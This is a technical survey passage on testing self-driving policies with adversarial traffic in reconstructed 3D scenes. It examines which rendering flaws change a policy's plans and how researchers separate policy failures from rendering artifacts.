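A tester can restrict the search to trajectories that the renderer is likely to draw well. For each candidate, the software compares the angle and distance from which the cameras would photograph the attacking vehicle with those in the recording. It rejects candidates that differ too much or subtracts a penalty from their score. The comparison needs only positions, so it can run before any rendering. To set the limit, the tester needs to know how large the difference can be before the policy responds differently to rendered images than to real ones. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, say that simulated results can be trusted only if perception is similar on real and rendered data.

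The limit excludes some of the most dangerous attacks. If the log shows a car only from behind, the search can make it brake or cut in but can't send it head-on towards the ego vehicle. If no camera came within 5 m of the car, the limit also excludes the last moments before an impact. A low failure rate therefore applies only to the remaining manoeuvres, and the tester should publish how many candidates the limit rejected and what kinds they were.

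A search can include a wider range of attacks if the renderer uses cars photographed from all sides, as HUGSIM does. A repair model like the one in *HorizonForge* (2026) also widens the range by removing the artifacts that Gaussians produce from new viewpoints, though it invents some detail.

In closed loop, the tester can't check every view in advance, because the views depend on how the policy drives. In some runs, the ego vehicle may stray so far from its recorded path that the images become unreliable. It is better to keep these runs and report them separately than to discard them, because discarding them can distort the collision rate. Suppose that in 100 runs the ego vehicle swerves 40 times and crashes in 10 of them, and stays in its lane 60 times and crashes in 40. The true collision rate is 50%, but discarding the swerves raises the measured rate to 67%, because it removes most of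 the runs in which the policy avoided a collision. A policy that avoids collisions by steering would then look worse than one that only brakes, even if it were safer.

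## Which rendering errors can change what a policy does?

Testers need to know which rendering errors affect a policy's plan before they can restrict a search to views that the renderer draws well. The errors that look worst to a person may not change the plan, and few people would notice some of the errors that can, such as an unlit brake light.

Most of these flaws arise because fitting adjusts a scene until it matches the photographs, and nothing corrects the parts that no photograph shows. An attack exposes those parts by bringing a vehicle closer than the cameras recorded it, turning it to show another side, and making the ego vehicle brake or swerve, which moves the cameras off their recorded path.

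### Bent lane markings

When the ego vehicle swerves in a reconstructed scene, the lane markings often bend or break up. Zhou and colleagues, who built HUGSIM, trace this to ground ellipsoids that match the recorded views but have the wrong geometry.

Images from a camera that drives straight along a lane contain little information about the height of a continuous marking. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the marking is 1.8 m to its left. A false marking that floats 0.3 m above the road, 1.44 m to the left, looks the same from every point of the drive. If the camera then moves 3 m to the left, the true marking is 1.2 m to its right, but the false one appears to lie on the road 1.95 m to its right, an error of 0.75 m. If the height error varies along the marking, so does the sideways error, and a straight marking appears curved.

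Zhou and colleagues first tried to correct misplaced ellipsoids by comparing the rendered depth with a reference depth. This didn't work, because they can still blend into a depth map that looks right. For instance, two equally weighted ellipsoids at 10 m and 20 m produce a rendered depth of 15 m, even though there is nothing at 15 m. HUGSIM therefore constrains the heights of the ellipsoids themselves.

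### Vehicles from a new side or at close range

*Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from UniAD's) distinguishes two reasons a reconstructed car can look wrong from a new angle. If the cameras recorded a surface only from other directions, the ellipsoids exist, but their direction-dependent colour is extrapolated and may be far off. If the cameras never recorded the surface, it has no ellipsoids, and the street shows through the hole.

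For the first problem, Hu and colleagues score how poorly the recording supports each ellipsoid i:

D_i = Σ_v w_v c_{i,v} (1 − S_{i,v}) / Σ_v w_v c_{i,v}

The sum runs over views v that a test might need. Here c is the ellipsoid's contribution to a view, and S is near 1 if recorded cameras saw the ellipsoid from a similar direction. The weight w is higher for views that occur in interactions such as cut-ins. Suppose an ellipsoid contributes equally to an ordinary view with S = 0.9 and to a cut-in view with S = 0.1 and twice the weight. Then D = (0.1 + 2 × 0.9) / 3 = 0.63, and the method shrinks the direction-dependent part of the ellipsoid's colour to 37% of its fitted strength. To fill the holes, the method adds ellipsoids from a generated car, but only where the original leaves pixels empty, so the recorded parts keep most of their real appearance.

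Even a well-recorded side of a car can render badly at close range. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide spans 120 pixels at 15 m and 600 pixels at 3 m. If the cameras never came nearer than 15 m, each recorded pixel covers 25 pixels in the close view, so ellipsoids that blended into a smooth door can separate into blobs with gaps between them. Position errors also take up more pixels, so a car whose box is 10 cm out of place is off by 7 pixels at 15 m and 33 pixels at 3 m. *CARLA-GS* (2026) reports tearing from new viewpoints, especially on nearby vehicles with few observations.

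These errors appear too late to matter much in a fast approach. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 10 m/s needs about 7 m to stop, so at 3 m the policy can no longer avoid the crash by braking. The errors matter more at low speed, or when the attacking vehicle draws alongside and stays there.

### Shadows, lamps, flicker and pedestrians

A car moved to a new place needs a new shadow and new lighting. HUGSIM's inserted cars have a shadow drawn for an overhead sun and keep the lighting of the place where they were photographed. *MADrive* (2025) estimates the light around the scene and recolours the car to match. The Waymo cameras don't cover all directions, so a diffusion model generates the missing part of the surroundings. *R3D2* (2025) applies diffusion to the inserted car itself, adding reflections on the bodywork and a shadow consistent with the sun.

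Brake lights and indicators are a less obvious problem. NuRec replays them as recorded, and Hu and colleagues point out that most other reconstructions store them as fixed colours, so the lights don't change to match an edited trajectory in either case.

Flicker can come from the vehicle boxes. If a box is 10 cm too far left in one frame and 10 cm too far right half a second later, the car seems to slide sideways at 0.4 m/s. Correcting each frame separately can make this worse. When Zhou and colleagues added strong noise to the boxes of KITTI, another driving dataset, separate corrections raised the average position error from 0.425 to 0.612 on their scale, while HUGSIM's unicycle model lowered it to 0.176. Repair models can also cause flicker if they edit each frame separately, so the repair model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, like Gen-NCAP's, also receives past frames.

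Pedestrians blur because many renderers treat them as rigid. These renderers combine all photographs of a person in one set of coordinates, as they do for a car, but the legs are in a different position in each photograph, so the fitted model blends these positions. A pedestrian rendered this way slides along the road without taking steps, which may remove a cue that a forecaster uses to tell walking from standing.

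### What image scores measure

The commonest score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a rendered image with a photograph from the same position. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and MSE as the mean squared difference between their pixels,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

Higher PSNR is better, and each increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenth of the squared error. PSNR averages over the whole frame, so it is a poor test of how well one vehicle is rendered. A car 30 m away might fill 0.2% of an image. If the rest of the image has a mean squared error of 0.0005, PSNR is 33.0 dB when the car is rendered equally well and 32.4 dB when the car's pixels are typically wrong by a fifth of the full brightness range. *Dash2Sim* (2026) also warns that whole-frame scores are a poor test of small objects.

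PSNR also needs a photograph, and none exists for most of the views that an attack creates. Researchers turn to scores that compare two sets of images without pairing them. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses an image-recognition network to convert every image into a list of numbers, then compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the real (r) and rendered (s) lists:

FID = |μ_r − μ_s|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½)

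Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each list had only one number, with averages of 2.0 and 2.5 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 across the two image sets, FID would be 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41.

The kernel inception distance (KID) starts from the same lists. It measures the similarity of two lists x and y of length d as k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³, and combines the average similarities:

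KID = mean k(real, real) + mean k(rendered, rendered) − 2 × mean k(real, rendered)

KID is about zero when rendered images resemble real ones as much as the real ones resemble each other. It works better than FID on small sets of images, where FID tends to be too high.

For both distances, lower is better. Neither measures whether objects are in the right place, so a set of sharp images with every car half a metre out of position could score well. The score also rises if the shifted camera captures different things, since even real photographs taken from the oncoming lane would differ somewhat from those taken in the ego vehicle's own lane.

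### Good scores on the recorded path

Zhou and colleagues tested HUGSIM's ground model on four nuScenes sequences and scored only the ground. They measured PSNR on held-out images near the recorded path. For KID, they also shifted the camera sideways and turned it slightly.

| Ground model | PSNR, near path | KID, near path | KID, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 27.44 | 0.039 | 0.196 |
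| Without the height constraint | 28.03 | 0.041 | 0.249 |
| With ellipsoid positions fixed | 26.91 | 0.039 | 0.242 |

Removing the height constraint improved PSNR by 0.59 dB, which lowers the typical pixel error from about 10.8 to 10.1 on a scale of 0 to 255, but it made shifted KID 27% worse. Without the constraint, training could match the recording more closely by moving some ellipsoids to the wrong height. A developer who tuned the renderer for PSNR would therefore have removed the constraint, even though it keeps lane markings straight in a swerve.

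The same thing happens when researchers compare whole methods. In *ReconDreamer#*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved the cameras in Waymo scenes 3 m and 6 m sideways, about one and two lanes. Besides FID, they measured how well a detector's vehicle boxes overlap with the annotated boxes projected into the new view, where 1 is a perfect match. They compared lane markings with a similar score, given in percent. In the table, FreeVS is a generative method, and ReconDreamer is an earlier version of their own system.

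| Method | PSNR, recorded | FID, 3 m | FID, 6 m | Vehicles, 3 m | Vehicles, 6 m | Lanes, 3 m | Lanes, 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | 36.50 | 130.75 | 213.04 | 0.498 | 0.374 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| FreeVS | 26.59 | 104.23 | 121.44 | 0.505 | 0.465 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| ReconDreamer | 34.31 | 93.56 | 149.19 | 0.539 | 0.467 | 54.6 | 52.6 |
| ReconDreamer# | 36.89 | 66.42 | 94.99 | 0.598 | 0.532 | 58.8 | 58.3 |

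Street Gaussians beats FreeVS by almost 10 dB on recorded views but does worse on every measure of shifted views. Every method loses quality as the shift grows from 3 m to 6 m, including ReconDreamer#, which has the best score in each column. Results are weaker on nuScenes, where ReconDreamer#'s vehicle overlap falls from 0.376 at 3 m to 0.277 at 6 m.

ReconDreamer# repairs shifted views with a generative model trained on pairs of damaged and clean images. Earlier methods made the damaged images by stopping reconstruction early, but that causes different flaws from a sideways shift. Liu and colleagues instead render a shifted drive, fit a second reconstruction to it, and use that to render the original path again. The resulting images have the flaws of a shifted view, and each can be paired with a real photograph. Repeating the process with each improved repair model lowered FID at a 6 m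 shift on Waymo from 108.10 to 94.99 over four generations.

Image quality can improve while lanes get worse. When Liu and colleagues used repeated repair without their new ground model, FID at 6 m improved from 111.92 to 100.11, but the lane score fell from 56.57 to 55.95. They warn that a repair model can produce a coherent but incorrect appearance where the recording provides no information. In an attack, the model could therefore draw a clean, unbroken lane line in the wrong place.

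One of their datasets, EUVS, has real photographs from a neighbouring lane, so they could calculate PSNR for views rendered from that lane. Street Gaussians scored 15.08 and ReconDreamer# 21.59, even with moving vehicles masked out. Those scores correspond to typical errors of about 18% and 8% of the brightness range, compared with about 1.5% for both methods on the recorded Waymo views. The scenes differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

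Another option, proposed in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), is to count how many mapped traffic signs a detector still finds after a sideways shift. This measures something closer to what a driving policy needs than FID does, though it tests signs rather than the attacking vehicle.

### How perception networks respond

In 2024, Lindström and colleagues ran the first large comparison of perception on real and rendered driving images. They used NeuRAD to render 111 daytime nuScenes scenes without heavy rain, and tested three object detectors and a network that maps lane dividers, road edges and crossings. NeuRAD had not trained on the test images, but the cameras stayed on the recorded path. The table gives mean average precision in percent.

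| Network | Real images | Rendered images | Drop | Drop after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (detector) | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58.1% | 23.9% |
| PETR (detector) | 38.6 | 20.2 | 47.7% | 32.4% |
| BEVFormer (detector) | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24.2% | 14.1% |
| MapTRv2 (mapping) | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16.3% | 11.9% |

All three detectors received the same images, but FCOS3D lost more than twice as large a share of its precision as BEVFormer. Whether a renderer is good enough therefore depends on the network, so a tester has to check it with the network under test.

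Lindström and colleagues wanted to make the networks more tolerant of rendering flaws instead of improving the renderer. For the last column, they trained an image-translation model to add radiance-field flaws to ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned each network on the altered images. This helped in every case, but PETR's precision on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4. Fine-tuning also changes the system under test, so the test results apply to the car on the road only if it runs the fine-tuned version.

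The fine-tuned networks still got worse when the cameras moved. Detection agreement compares a network's detections on rendered images with its detections on real ones, adjusted for the shift. BEVFormer's agreement was 77.4% on the recorded path, 68.3% after a shift of 1 m and 59.5% after 2 m. FCOS3D's agreement fell from 61.6% on the recorded path to 42.6% after 1 m and 39.7% after 2 m.

Only part of that decline comes from the renderer. When Lindström and colleagues rotated the cameras by 30 degrees, the mapping network's precision fell from 56.0 to 19.3, even though it had already trained on rendered images. After they added rotated views to its training, its precision at the same angle was 43.3. The renderer hadn't changed, so much of the original drop must have come from the network's inexperience with such views. Real photographs taken during a violent swerve might have lowered its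 precision too.

The study also tested whether image scores predict detection agreement from one scene to the next. For BEVFormer without fine-tuning, agreement had a correlation of 0.49 with PSNR and −0.67 with FID, which is negative because a lower FID is better. FID is therefore the better predictor of the two, but it accounts for only about 45% of the variation in agreement between scenes.

### How far the plan moves

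Perception can get worse without affecting the plan, for instance if the network misses only distant parked cars. In Li and colleagues' tests of DecoupleGS, UniAD's plans were on average 0.76 m from the human's path with real images, 0.82 m with DecoupleGS renderings, 0.94 m with HUGSIM, 1.02 m with OASim and 1.15 m with RealEngine. The minimum time to collision fell from 3.5 seconds with real images to 3.3 with DecoupleGS and 2.4 with RealEngine, so rendering alone made UniAD's driving look more dangerous.

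A change in average error can hide larger changes in individual plans. If rendering moves one plan 0.6 m away from the human's path and another 0.6 m towards it, the average stays the same. Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSim*, avoid this by comparing each plan with the one the same network makes from real images. They pass real and rendered frames through UniAD's image encoder, which turns them into an internal bird's-eye-view representation. They leave the later stages unchanged and compare the detections, maps and plans that come out. (They don't score the internal representations directly, because some differences in them have no effect on the output.)

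UniAD also keeps a memory of earlier frames, so the tests used both real and rendered history. The renderer was SplatAD, and the 3,858 frames came from all 150 nuScenes validation scenes. In the last row, the network gets no new frame and reuses its representation from half a second earlier, corrected only for the ego vehicle's motion.

| What UniAD receives | Overlap of detections | Average change in plan | Change at 3 s |
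|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered frame, real history | 0.75 | 0.31 m | 0.64 m |
| Rendered frame, rendered history | 0.55 | 0.61 m | 1.19 m |
| No new frame | 0.57 | 0.62 m | 1.14 m |

In a closed-loop test, the whole history soon consists of rendered frames, as in the second row. Rendering then changes the plan about as much as withholding half a second of new information does. Every vehicle in these scenes followed its recorded path, so the change is probably larger in an attacked scene.

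The problem also appeared when Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on another dataset, with TransFuser in place of UniAD and with OmniRe, a Gaussian-splatting method, in place of SplatAD. TransFuser's plans moved by 0.61 m on average, and by 1.60 m at the end of its four-second plan.

FlowSim's solution is to skip the images and use a second network to predict the policy's next internal representation from the previous one, the map and the other vehicles' bounding boxes. Starting from a real frame, the network's predictions shifted UniAD's plan by 0.53 m when predicting half a second ahead and 0.66 m at four seconds. Each step takes 0.04 seconds. In an attack, this method would remove smeared doors and bent lines, but the policy's image encoder would never process the attacking vehicle, so the test could miss a real failure to detect it. Each policy also needs its own prediction network.

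A rendering error can matter even when the policy's output stays the same, because the policy may be relying on different parts of the scene. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real images with matching images from ten diffusion-based generators, using one steering network and two that segment the road. To find what each output depended on, they looked for the smallest change to the image that would shift the output by a set amount, then compared which pixels had to change in the real and generated images. How closely the outputs agreed was at most a weak guide to whether the network had relied on the same parts of the scene. A steering network could, for example, give the right angle in both images but follow the lane edge in one and an artifact in the sky in the other, which would become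 a problem once an attack changed the scene. They didn't test images from splatting, so it is unclear how common this is in reconstructed scenes.

### Errors that have changed the driving

The clearest evidence concerns incomplete vehicles and comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared how GTRS-Dense drives when the attacking vehicle is fitted to the log and when their system, RECAST, generates a complete one. They removed all other traffic from the scenes and always calculated collisions from the recorded vehicle's box, so the shape of the generated car couldn't directly affect the count.

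The complete car raised the share of collision-free runs by 40.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 55.6). The interval is wide because there were only nine scenes. The smallest predicted time to collision in a run rose on average from 0.80 to 2.15 seconds. The planner covered about 17% of its route with either car, so in many of the extra collision-free runs it may have slowed down or stopped instead of driving past, which would be a reasonable response to a car blocking the lane.

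Completing the car seems to matter much more than the method used to complete it. The table compares different cars on the same reconstructed streets. Its last column gives the FID between image crops around the car and real Waymo images. Zhao and colleagues measured it in separate runs with fixed trajectories, so the planner's reactions couldn't affect it.

| Attacking vehicle | Runs without a collision | FID of the car |
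|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians, fitted to the log | 12 of 54 | 193.56 |
| TRELLIS, a general image-to-3D model | 33 of 54 | 126.14 |
| Asset Harvester | 30 of 54 | 124.61 |
| RECAST | 34 of 54 | 124.74 |

RECAST lowered the distance by 35.6%, but its base model, TRELLIS, had already achieved nearly all of that reduction without extra training on cars. Among the complete cars, FID does little to predict how the planner will respond. Asset Harvester has the best FID of the three but the fewest collision-free runs, though a difference of four runs could be chance. A car reconstructed with OmniRe, on OmniRe's version of the streets, had a slightly worse FID than the Street Gaussians car (197.41) but more collision-free runs (19).

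The experiment can't show which flaw in the fitted car misled the planner, because replacing the car removes the holes, blurry paint and wrong outline all at once. RECAST also adds a dark patch under the new car as a shadow.

Rendered vehicle lights have also changed how a policy drives. Hu and colleagues built a simulator that turns on other vehicles' brake lights for planned slowdowns and flashes their indicators before lane changes. They tested it with Alpamayo 1.5, a planner that received two front-camera images a second, in 288 difficult six-second scenarios. The rendered signals affected how the ego vehicle drove in a quarter of the scenarios. Small differences can grow in closed loop, so some of these changes might have followed from any edit to the pixels. Still, an attacking vehicle that brakes without brake lights doesn't give the warning a real one would, which makes the test unfairly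 hard.

The evidence on bent lane markings covers the output of a mapping network, but not how a policy drives. Shifted and rotated views clearly change that output, but part of the effect comes from unfamiliar viewpoints, and Lindström and colleagues didn't connect the network to a planner. A direct test would have a policy drive the same swerve in HUGSIM with the ground model's height constraint on and off.

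The evidence on wrong shadows, flicker and rigid pedestrians comes mostly from people looking at the images. *SPVC* (2026) comes closest to testing how mismatched lighting affects driving. It repairs the artifacts from large camera shifts and the mismatch between inserted cars and their surroundings, and VAD did better on NeuroNCAP after training on the repaired scenes. That result supports using the repaired scenes for training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a shadow on a plan. Flicker may partly explain why UniAD's plans moved twice as far with a rendered history, since a network that uses earlier frames can wrongly detect motion when the image jumps between them. Pedestrians have been tested least, because NeuroNCAP leaves them out and RECAST doesn't yet generate them.

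## How can a policy failure be told from a rendering failure?

A renderer's flaws can change a policy's plans without contributing to a particular crash. The direct way to test whether they contributed would be to stage the same attack in front of real cameras. That is slow and expensive, so most studies rely on indirect checks, which vary a lot in how much they can rule out.

### The missing measurement

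A tester can use real or rendered sensor data, and an ordinary or an attacked scene. Write the policy's failure rate in each combination as follows:

| | Ordinary scene | Attacked scene |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | R₀ | R₁ (missing) |
| Rendered data | S₀ | S₁ |

The attack never happened, so no recording supplies R₁. The tester wants R₁ − R₀, the harm the attack would do with real sensors, but can measure only S₁ − S₀. Xu and colleagues made the latter possible for Challenger by re-rendering the unaltered scenes as a control. The two differences are related by

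S₁ − S₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + [(S₁ − R₁) − (S₀ − R₀)]

The square brackets contain the harm from rendering in attacked scenes minus the harm from rendering in ordinary ones. If the two are equal, subtracting the control gives the true effect of the attack. If rendering does more harm in attacked scenes, the result wrongly includes the extra harm in the attack's effect.

Suppose R₀ is 5%, S₀ is 10% and S₁ is 50%. Subtracting S₀ from S₁ gives an attack effect of 40 percentage points. This is correct if rendering adds 5 points in attacked scenes too, which would make R₁ 45%. But if rendering adds 25 points in attacked scenes, R₁ is 25% and the true effect is 20 points. The three measured rates are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish between them.

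Dividing by the control, as in the comparison of Challenger's collision rates, instead assumes that rendering multiplies the failure rate by the same factor in ordinary and attacked scenes. In the example, rendering doubles the rate in ordinary scenes. If it also doubles the rate in attacked scenes, R₁ is 25%. Division then correctly gives a fivefold increase, while subtraction overstates the increase by 20 percentage points.

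Rendering errors probably do more harm under attack, because the outcome depends on one vehicle, which is often shown closer or from a different side than in the recording. A tester can partly control for this with a harmless edit that puts the same vehicle at a similar distance and angle but on a path that stays clear of the ego vehicle. The tester can also re-render real cut-ins and hard stops from the logs and compare the policy's plans with those it makes from the photographs. This gives a mild version of R₁, but it understates the rendering error under attack because the renderer has photographs of exactly those views.

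### Five hundred attacked segments

In *Driving in Corner Case*, Jiaheng Geng and colleagues attack UniAD and VAD in closed loop. They take traffic from more than 500 segments of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded vehicle tracks and road maps. A lightweight simulator, MetaDrive, moves the vehicles, and an image generator draws the camera views.

Each segment runs twice. In the first episode, the other vehicles replay their recorded motion while the policy drives, and the software saves the policy's path. A prediction network then proposes 32 paths for the attacking vehicle and gives each a probability p. The software picks the path with the highest score:

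score = p × c^(w_c) × exp(−w_j J), where c = γ^(t_c − 1)

Here t_c is the time step at which the path first hits the ego vehicle's saved path, and γ is between 0 and 1, so earlier collisions score higher. J measures jerk, and w_c and w_j are weights. With γ = 0.9, w_c = 1 and no jerk, a path with a probability of 0.10 that hits at step 5 scores 0.10 × 0.656 = 0.066. A path with a probability of 0.05 that hits at step 1 scores 0.05, so the software selects the more natural path even though it hits later. In the second episode, the attacking vehicle drives the chosen path, and the policy can react. The attack targets the path that the policy drove in the first episode, so UniAD and VAD can face different attacks in the same segment.

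The generator is a version of the image model Stable Diffusion converted to flow matching, which CompoSIA also uses to turn noise into images. It generates each image in only ten steps from the projected vehicle boxes, the lane markings and the previous frame. Geng and colleagues trained it on nuScenes, the dataset UniAD and VAD were also trained on. The policy gets new images twice a second.

| Policy | Traffic | Segments completed | No-collision score | Driving score |
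|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Replayed | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.683 |
| UniAD | Attacked | 0.398 | 0.550 | 0.356 |
| VAD | Replayed | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.615 |
| VAD | Attacked | 0.408 | 0.574 | 0.340 |

To check the images, Geng and colleagues ran UniAD on real nuScenes frames and on generated copies. They describe the gap in its performance as minimal on most perception measures. UniAD's road scores fell fairly little, from 69.15 to 63.07 for drivable area and from 31.31 to 28.52 for lanes. But its detection mAP fell by about half, from 37.93 to 18.46, which matters because an attack depends on whether the policy detects a vehicle.

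The completion rates in the table, S₀ and S₁, both come from generated images. The detection scores cover both real and generated images, but only for ordinary scenes from another dataset. No result links the halved mAP to the completion rates, and the completion rate with real images is missing even for ordinary traffic.

UniAD's good result in replayed traffic doesn't show that it detected vehicles well, because a policy can complete many ordinary segments without noticing the car in the next lane. If only one ordinary segment in ten required UniAD to react to a car, missing 30% of those cars would lower completion by just three percentage points. Under attack, it has to notice one particular car. If bad images make it miss that car in a share m of the attacked segments, all of which then fail, and it would fail in a share q even with real images, the completion rate is (1 − m)(1 − q),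 assuming the two are independent. To match UniAD's 0.398, q must be 60% if m is zero, 43% if m is 30%, and 20% if m is 50%. The published result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of either 60% or 20% on real images.

These values of m are only illustrations. The true m could be small, because the mAP averages over ten classes and all distances, and a car about to hit the ego vehicle is larger in the image than most.

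Geng and colleagues conclude from one example that image quality didn't cause the failures. UniAD and VAD both get through a junction in replayed traffic but crash there under attack, in images that the researchers find almost indistinguishable from real ones. UniAD's crash gives the conclusion some support, because its plan bends away from the attacking vehicle, which it had therefore probably detected. VAD doesn't try to avoid the vehicle, so it may not have detected it. One scene picked as an illustration also can't establish why the policies failed across all 500. Both policies output their detections, so the team could have counted how often each one detected the attacking vehicle in time.

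Some failures may result from neither the policy nor the images, because the score doesn't account for whether the ego vehicle can escape. The attack makes the test much harder, but nobody knows how much of UniAD's 47-point drop would remain with real cameras.

### NeuroNCAP's checks

Ljungbergh and colleagues did more to separate the two causes. They rendered their 14 source recordings without changes and ran both policies on the result in open loop. Planning error changed slightly, and the share of three-second plans that led to a collision rose from 0.21% on the original images to 0.24% on the rendered ones for UniAD and fell from 0.11% to 0.08% for VAD. The detection score (NDS), which covered only objects within 30 m and excluded pedestrians, fell from 0.490 to 0.489 for UniAD and from 0.449 to 0.413 for VAD.

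This rules out a renderer that disrupts the policies everywhere, but not problems with rendering the attacking vehicle, because every vehicle was still on its recorded path. The averages can also hide changes in individual plans.

Lin and colleagues similarly took it as confirmation of HUGSIM's fidelity that three policies predicted motion about equally well on real and rendered recordings. In closed loop, UniAD's error grew much larger, which they attribute to the policy. But agreement on the recorded path can't show whether the renderer contributed to the error once the vehicle left that path.

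Ljungbergh and colleagues also measured recall, the share of moments at which the policy detected the attacking vehicle, in the attacked scenes themselves. The last column shows forecasting accuracy, the share of moments at which the policy correctly predicted where a vehicle 15–25 m away would be three seconds later.

| Scenario | Policy | 5–15 m | 15–25 m | 25–35 m | Forecast, 15–25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
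| Stationary | UniAD | 97% | 98% | 89% | 90% |
| Stationary | VAD | 100% | 96% | 70% | 80% |
| Frontal | UniAD | 83% | 97% | 90% | 91% |
| Frontal | VAD | 96% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| Side | UniAD | 92% | 96% | 65% | 63% |
| Side | VAD | 90% | 64% | 44% | 51% |

The policies therefore detect the attacking vehicle at least some of the time, except perhaps VAD in the side scenarios. VAD's recall is low there partly because it is designed to cover only 15 m to each side.

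The test is lenient so that ordinary uncertainty about position doesn't look like a rendering failure. A detection counts if it overlaps the vehicle at all or if its centre is within 2 m. But a detection that counts can still be almost 2 m off to the side, which can put a stopped car in the wrong lane. Recall also doesn't account for false detections, so it wouldn't fall if a rendering artifact looked like a car in the next lane, even though that artifact could stop a policy from swerving.

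UniAD's recall for oncoming cars drops from 97% to 83% as they get closer, although nearby cars are normally easier to detect. Ljungbergh and colleagues acknowledge that very close objects have visible artifacts, which might explain the drop. If both vehicles drive at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks from 15 m to 5 m in half a second, so the drop probably comes too late to affect most outcomes.

### What the braking rule can and can't show

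The simple braking rule gives the best evidence in the stationary scenarios. From the same starting conditions, the rule crashed in 9.6% of runs and UniAD's unprocessed plans crashed in 87.8%. So in at least 78.2% of runs, UniAD hit a car that the rule avoided using UniAD's own detections. For VAD, the equivalent figure is 90.2%.

In the frontal and side scenarios, the rule crashed every time. A car with no detector would have done the same, so the collision rates can't be used to tell whether the policy detected the attacking vehicle in time. More useful rules would steer around a detected car in the frontal scenarios and brake in the side scenarios for any car whose predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's.

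*LaWanle* (2026) still cites NeuroNCAP's collision rates of 89% for UniAD and 93% for VAD, each averaged over the three scenario types, as evidence about the planners. The evidence that the planners are at fault is strong for stationary cars. For oncoming and crossing cars it depends on recall, and it is fairly weak for VAD with crossing cars.

### Correct detections, damaged features

Even in the stationary scenarios, the argument has a gap. The braking rule uses the detector's boxes, but UniAD's planner uses learned feature vectors. A rendering error could leave the boxes correct and still disturb features that the planner needs.

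Suppose a network describes a car ahead with two numbers, a and b. The detector reports a car if a is above 0.5, and the planner brakes if a + b is above 1. A real image gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, so the detector finds the car and the planner brakes. A rendered image gives a = 0.9 and b = −0.2. The detector still finds the car, but the sum is 0.7, so the planner drives on. The braking rule, which relies on the detector, would stop while the planner would crash, as in NeuroNCAP, and the renderer would be the cause.

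Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that perception scores and planning performance can diverge. They ran LTF, the camera-only version of TransFuser, on real views, on rendered copies of those views, and on rendered views from other positions the car might have reached, up to 2 m to either side. The segmentation score measures how well LTF's map of roads, walkways and vehicles overlaps with the correct one. The segmentation and planning scores are both out of 100.

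| Images | Segmentation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, shifted position | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Cao and colleagues argue that unfamiliar positions, not artifacts, cause most of the 16.8-point drop in planning, because segmentation hardly changes between the two rendered sets. They may be right, since those positions are harder for any policy. But between the top two rows, segmentation fell by 8.4 points while planning fell by only 1.3, so a steady segmentation score doesn't establish that the shifted images were good enough for planning. Results on real images from the shifted positions would settle the question, but the table lacks them for the same reason it lacks R₁.

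Theocharous and colleagues instead changed the planner and kept perception frozen. Retraining cut SparseDrive's NeuroNCAP collision rate by almost half, while its recall of the attacking vehicle between 5 and 35 m rose only from 93.5% to 96.7%. Adding nine manoeuvres for the planner to choose from had alone, without training, raised the collision rate from 52.7% to 57.0%. The features from NeuroNCAP's images therefore contained enough information to avoid nearly half of the original collisions.

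That still doesn't prove that the original planner would have crashed with real images. The retrained planner learned partly from rendered scenes, so it may have learned to interpret features that rendering distorts. Its training scenes came from Street Gaussians and a repair model, while NeuroNCAP uses NeuRAD, so it can't simply have memorised one renderer's flaws. It may still have learned to tolerate rendered cars in general, which is harder to rule out.

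The same experiment gives little evidence about why UniAD fails. Its overall collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The rate fell from 33.1% to 23.1% for stationary cars but rose slightly for the other two types. Either the features lacked something the planner needed, or the planner didn't learn what to do from the training.

Testers could avoid damaged features by skipping images altogether, as Wu and colleagues do with FlowSim, but they would no longer be testing whether the policy detects the attacking vehicle.

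### Swapping the renderer

A more direct check is to repeat the attack with another renderer and change nothing else. Zhao and colleagues did this for the attacking vehicle alone by replacing the fitted car with a complete one. On streets reconstructed with OmniRe, the replacement also raised the number of collision-free runs from 19 to 32 or 33 out of 54, depending on which network generated the car.

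Runs that end in a crash with both renderers are the most useful evidence that the policy is at fault, but Zhao and colleagues' totals don't show how many there were. In their main comparison, 42 of the 54 runs ended in a collision with the fitted car and 20 with the complete one, so between 8 and 20 runs could have crashed with both. A table of paired outcomes would give the exact number without any new runs.

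A crash in both sets of renderings is stronger evidence of a policy failure if the renderers have different weaknesses. Two splatting methods fitted to the same log both lack the sides of the car that no camera recorded, so they can cause the same policy error. Pairing a fitted scene with a generative model is a better check.

In closed loop, a small difference in one image can send the ego vehicle down a different path, after which the two runs are no longer comparable. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* avoids this when measuring video quality by taking paths that policies had already driven in AlpaSim and replaying each one, unchanged, through both NuRec and OmniDreams. A tester could also feed both videos to the policy and look for the first moment its plans diverge. The difference between the two images at that moment would be the first possible cause to investigate.

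### Repairing the artifact and running the test again

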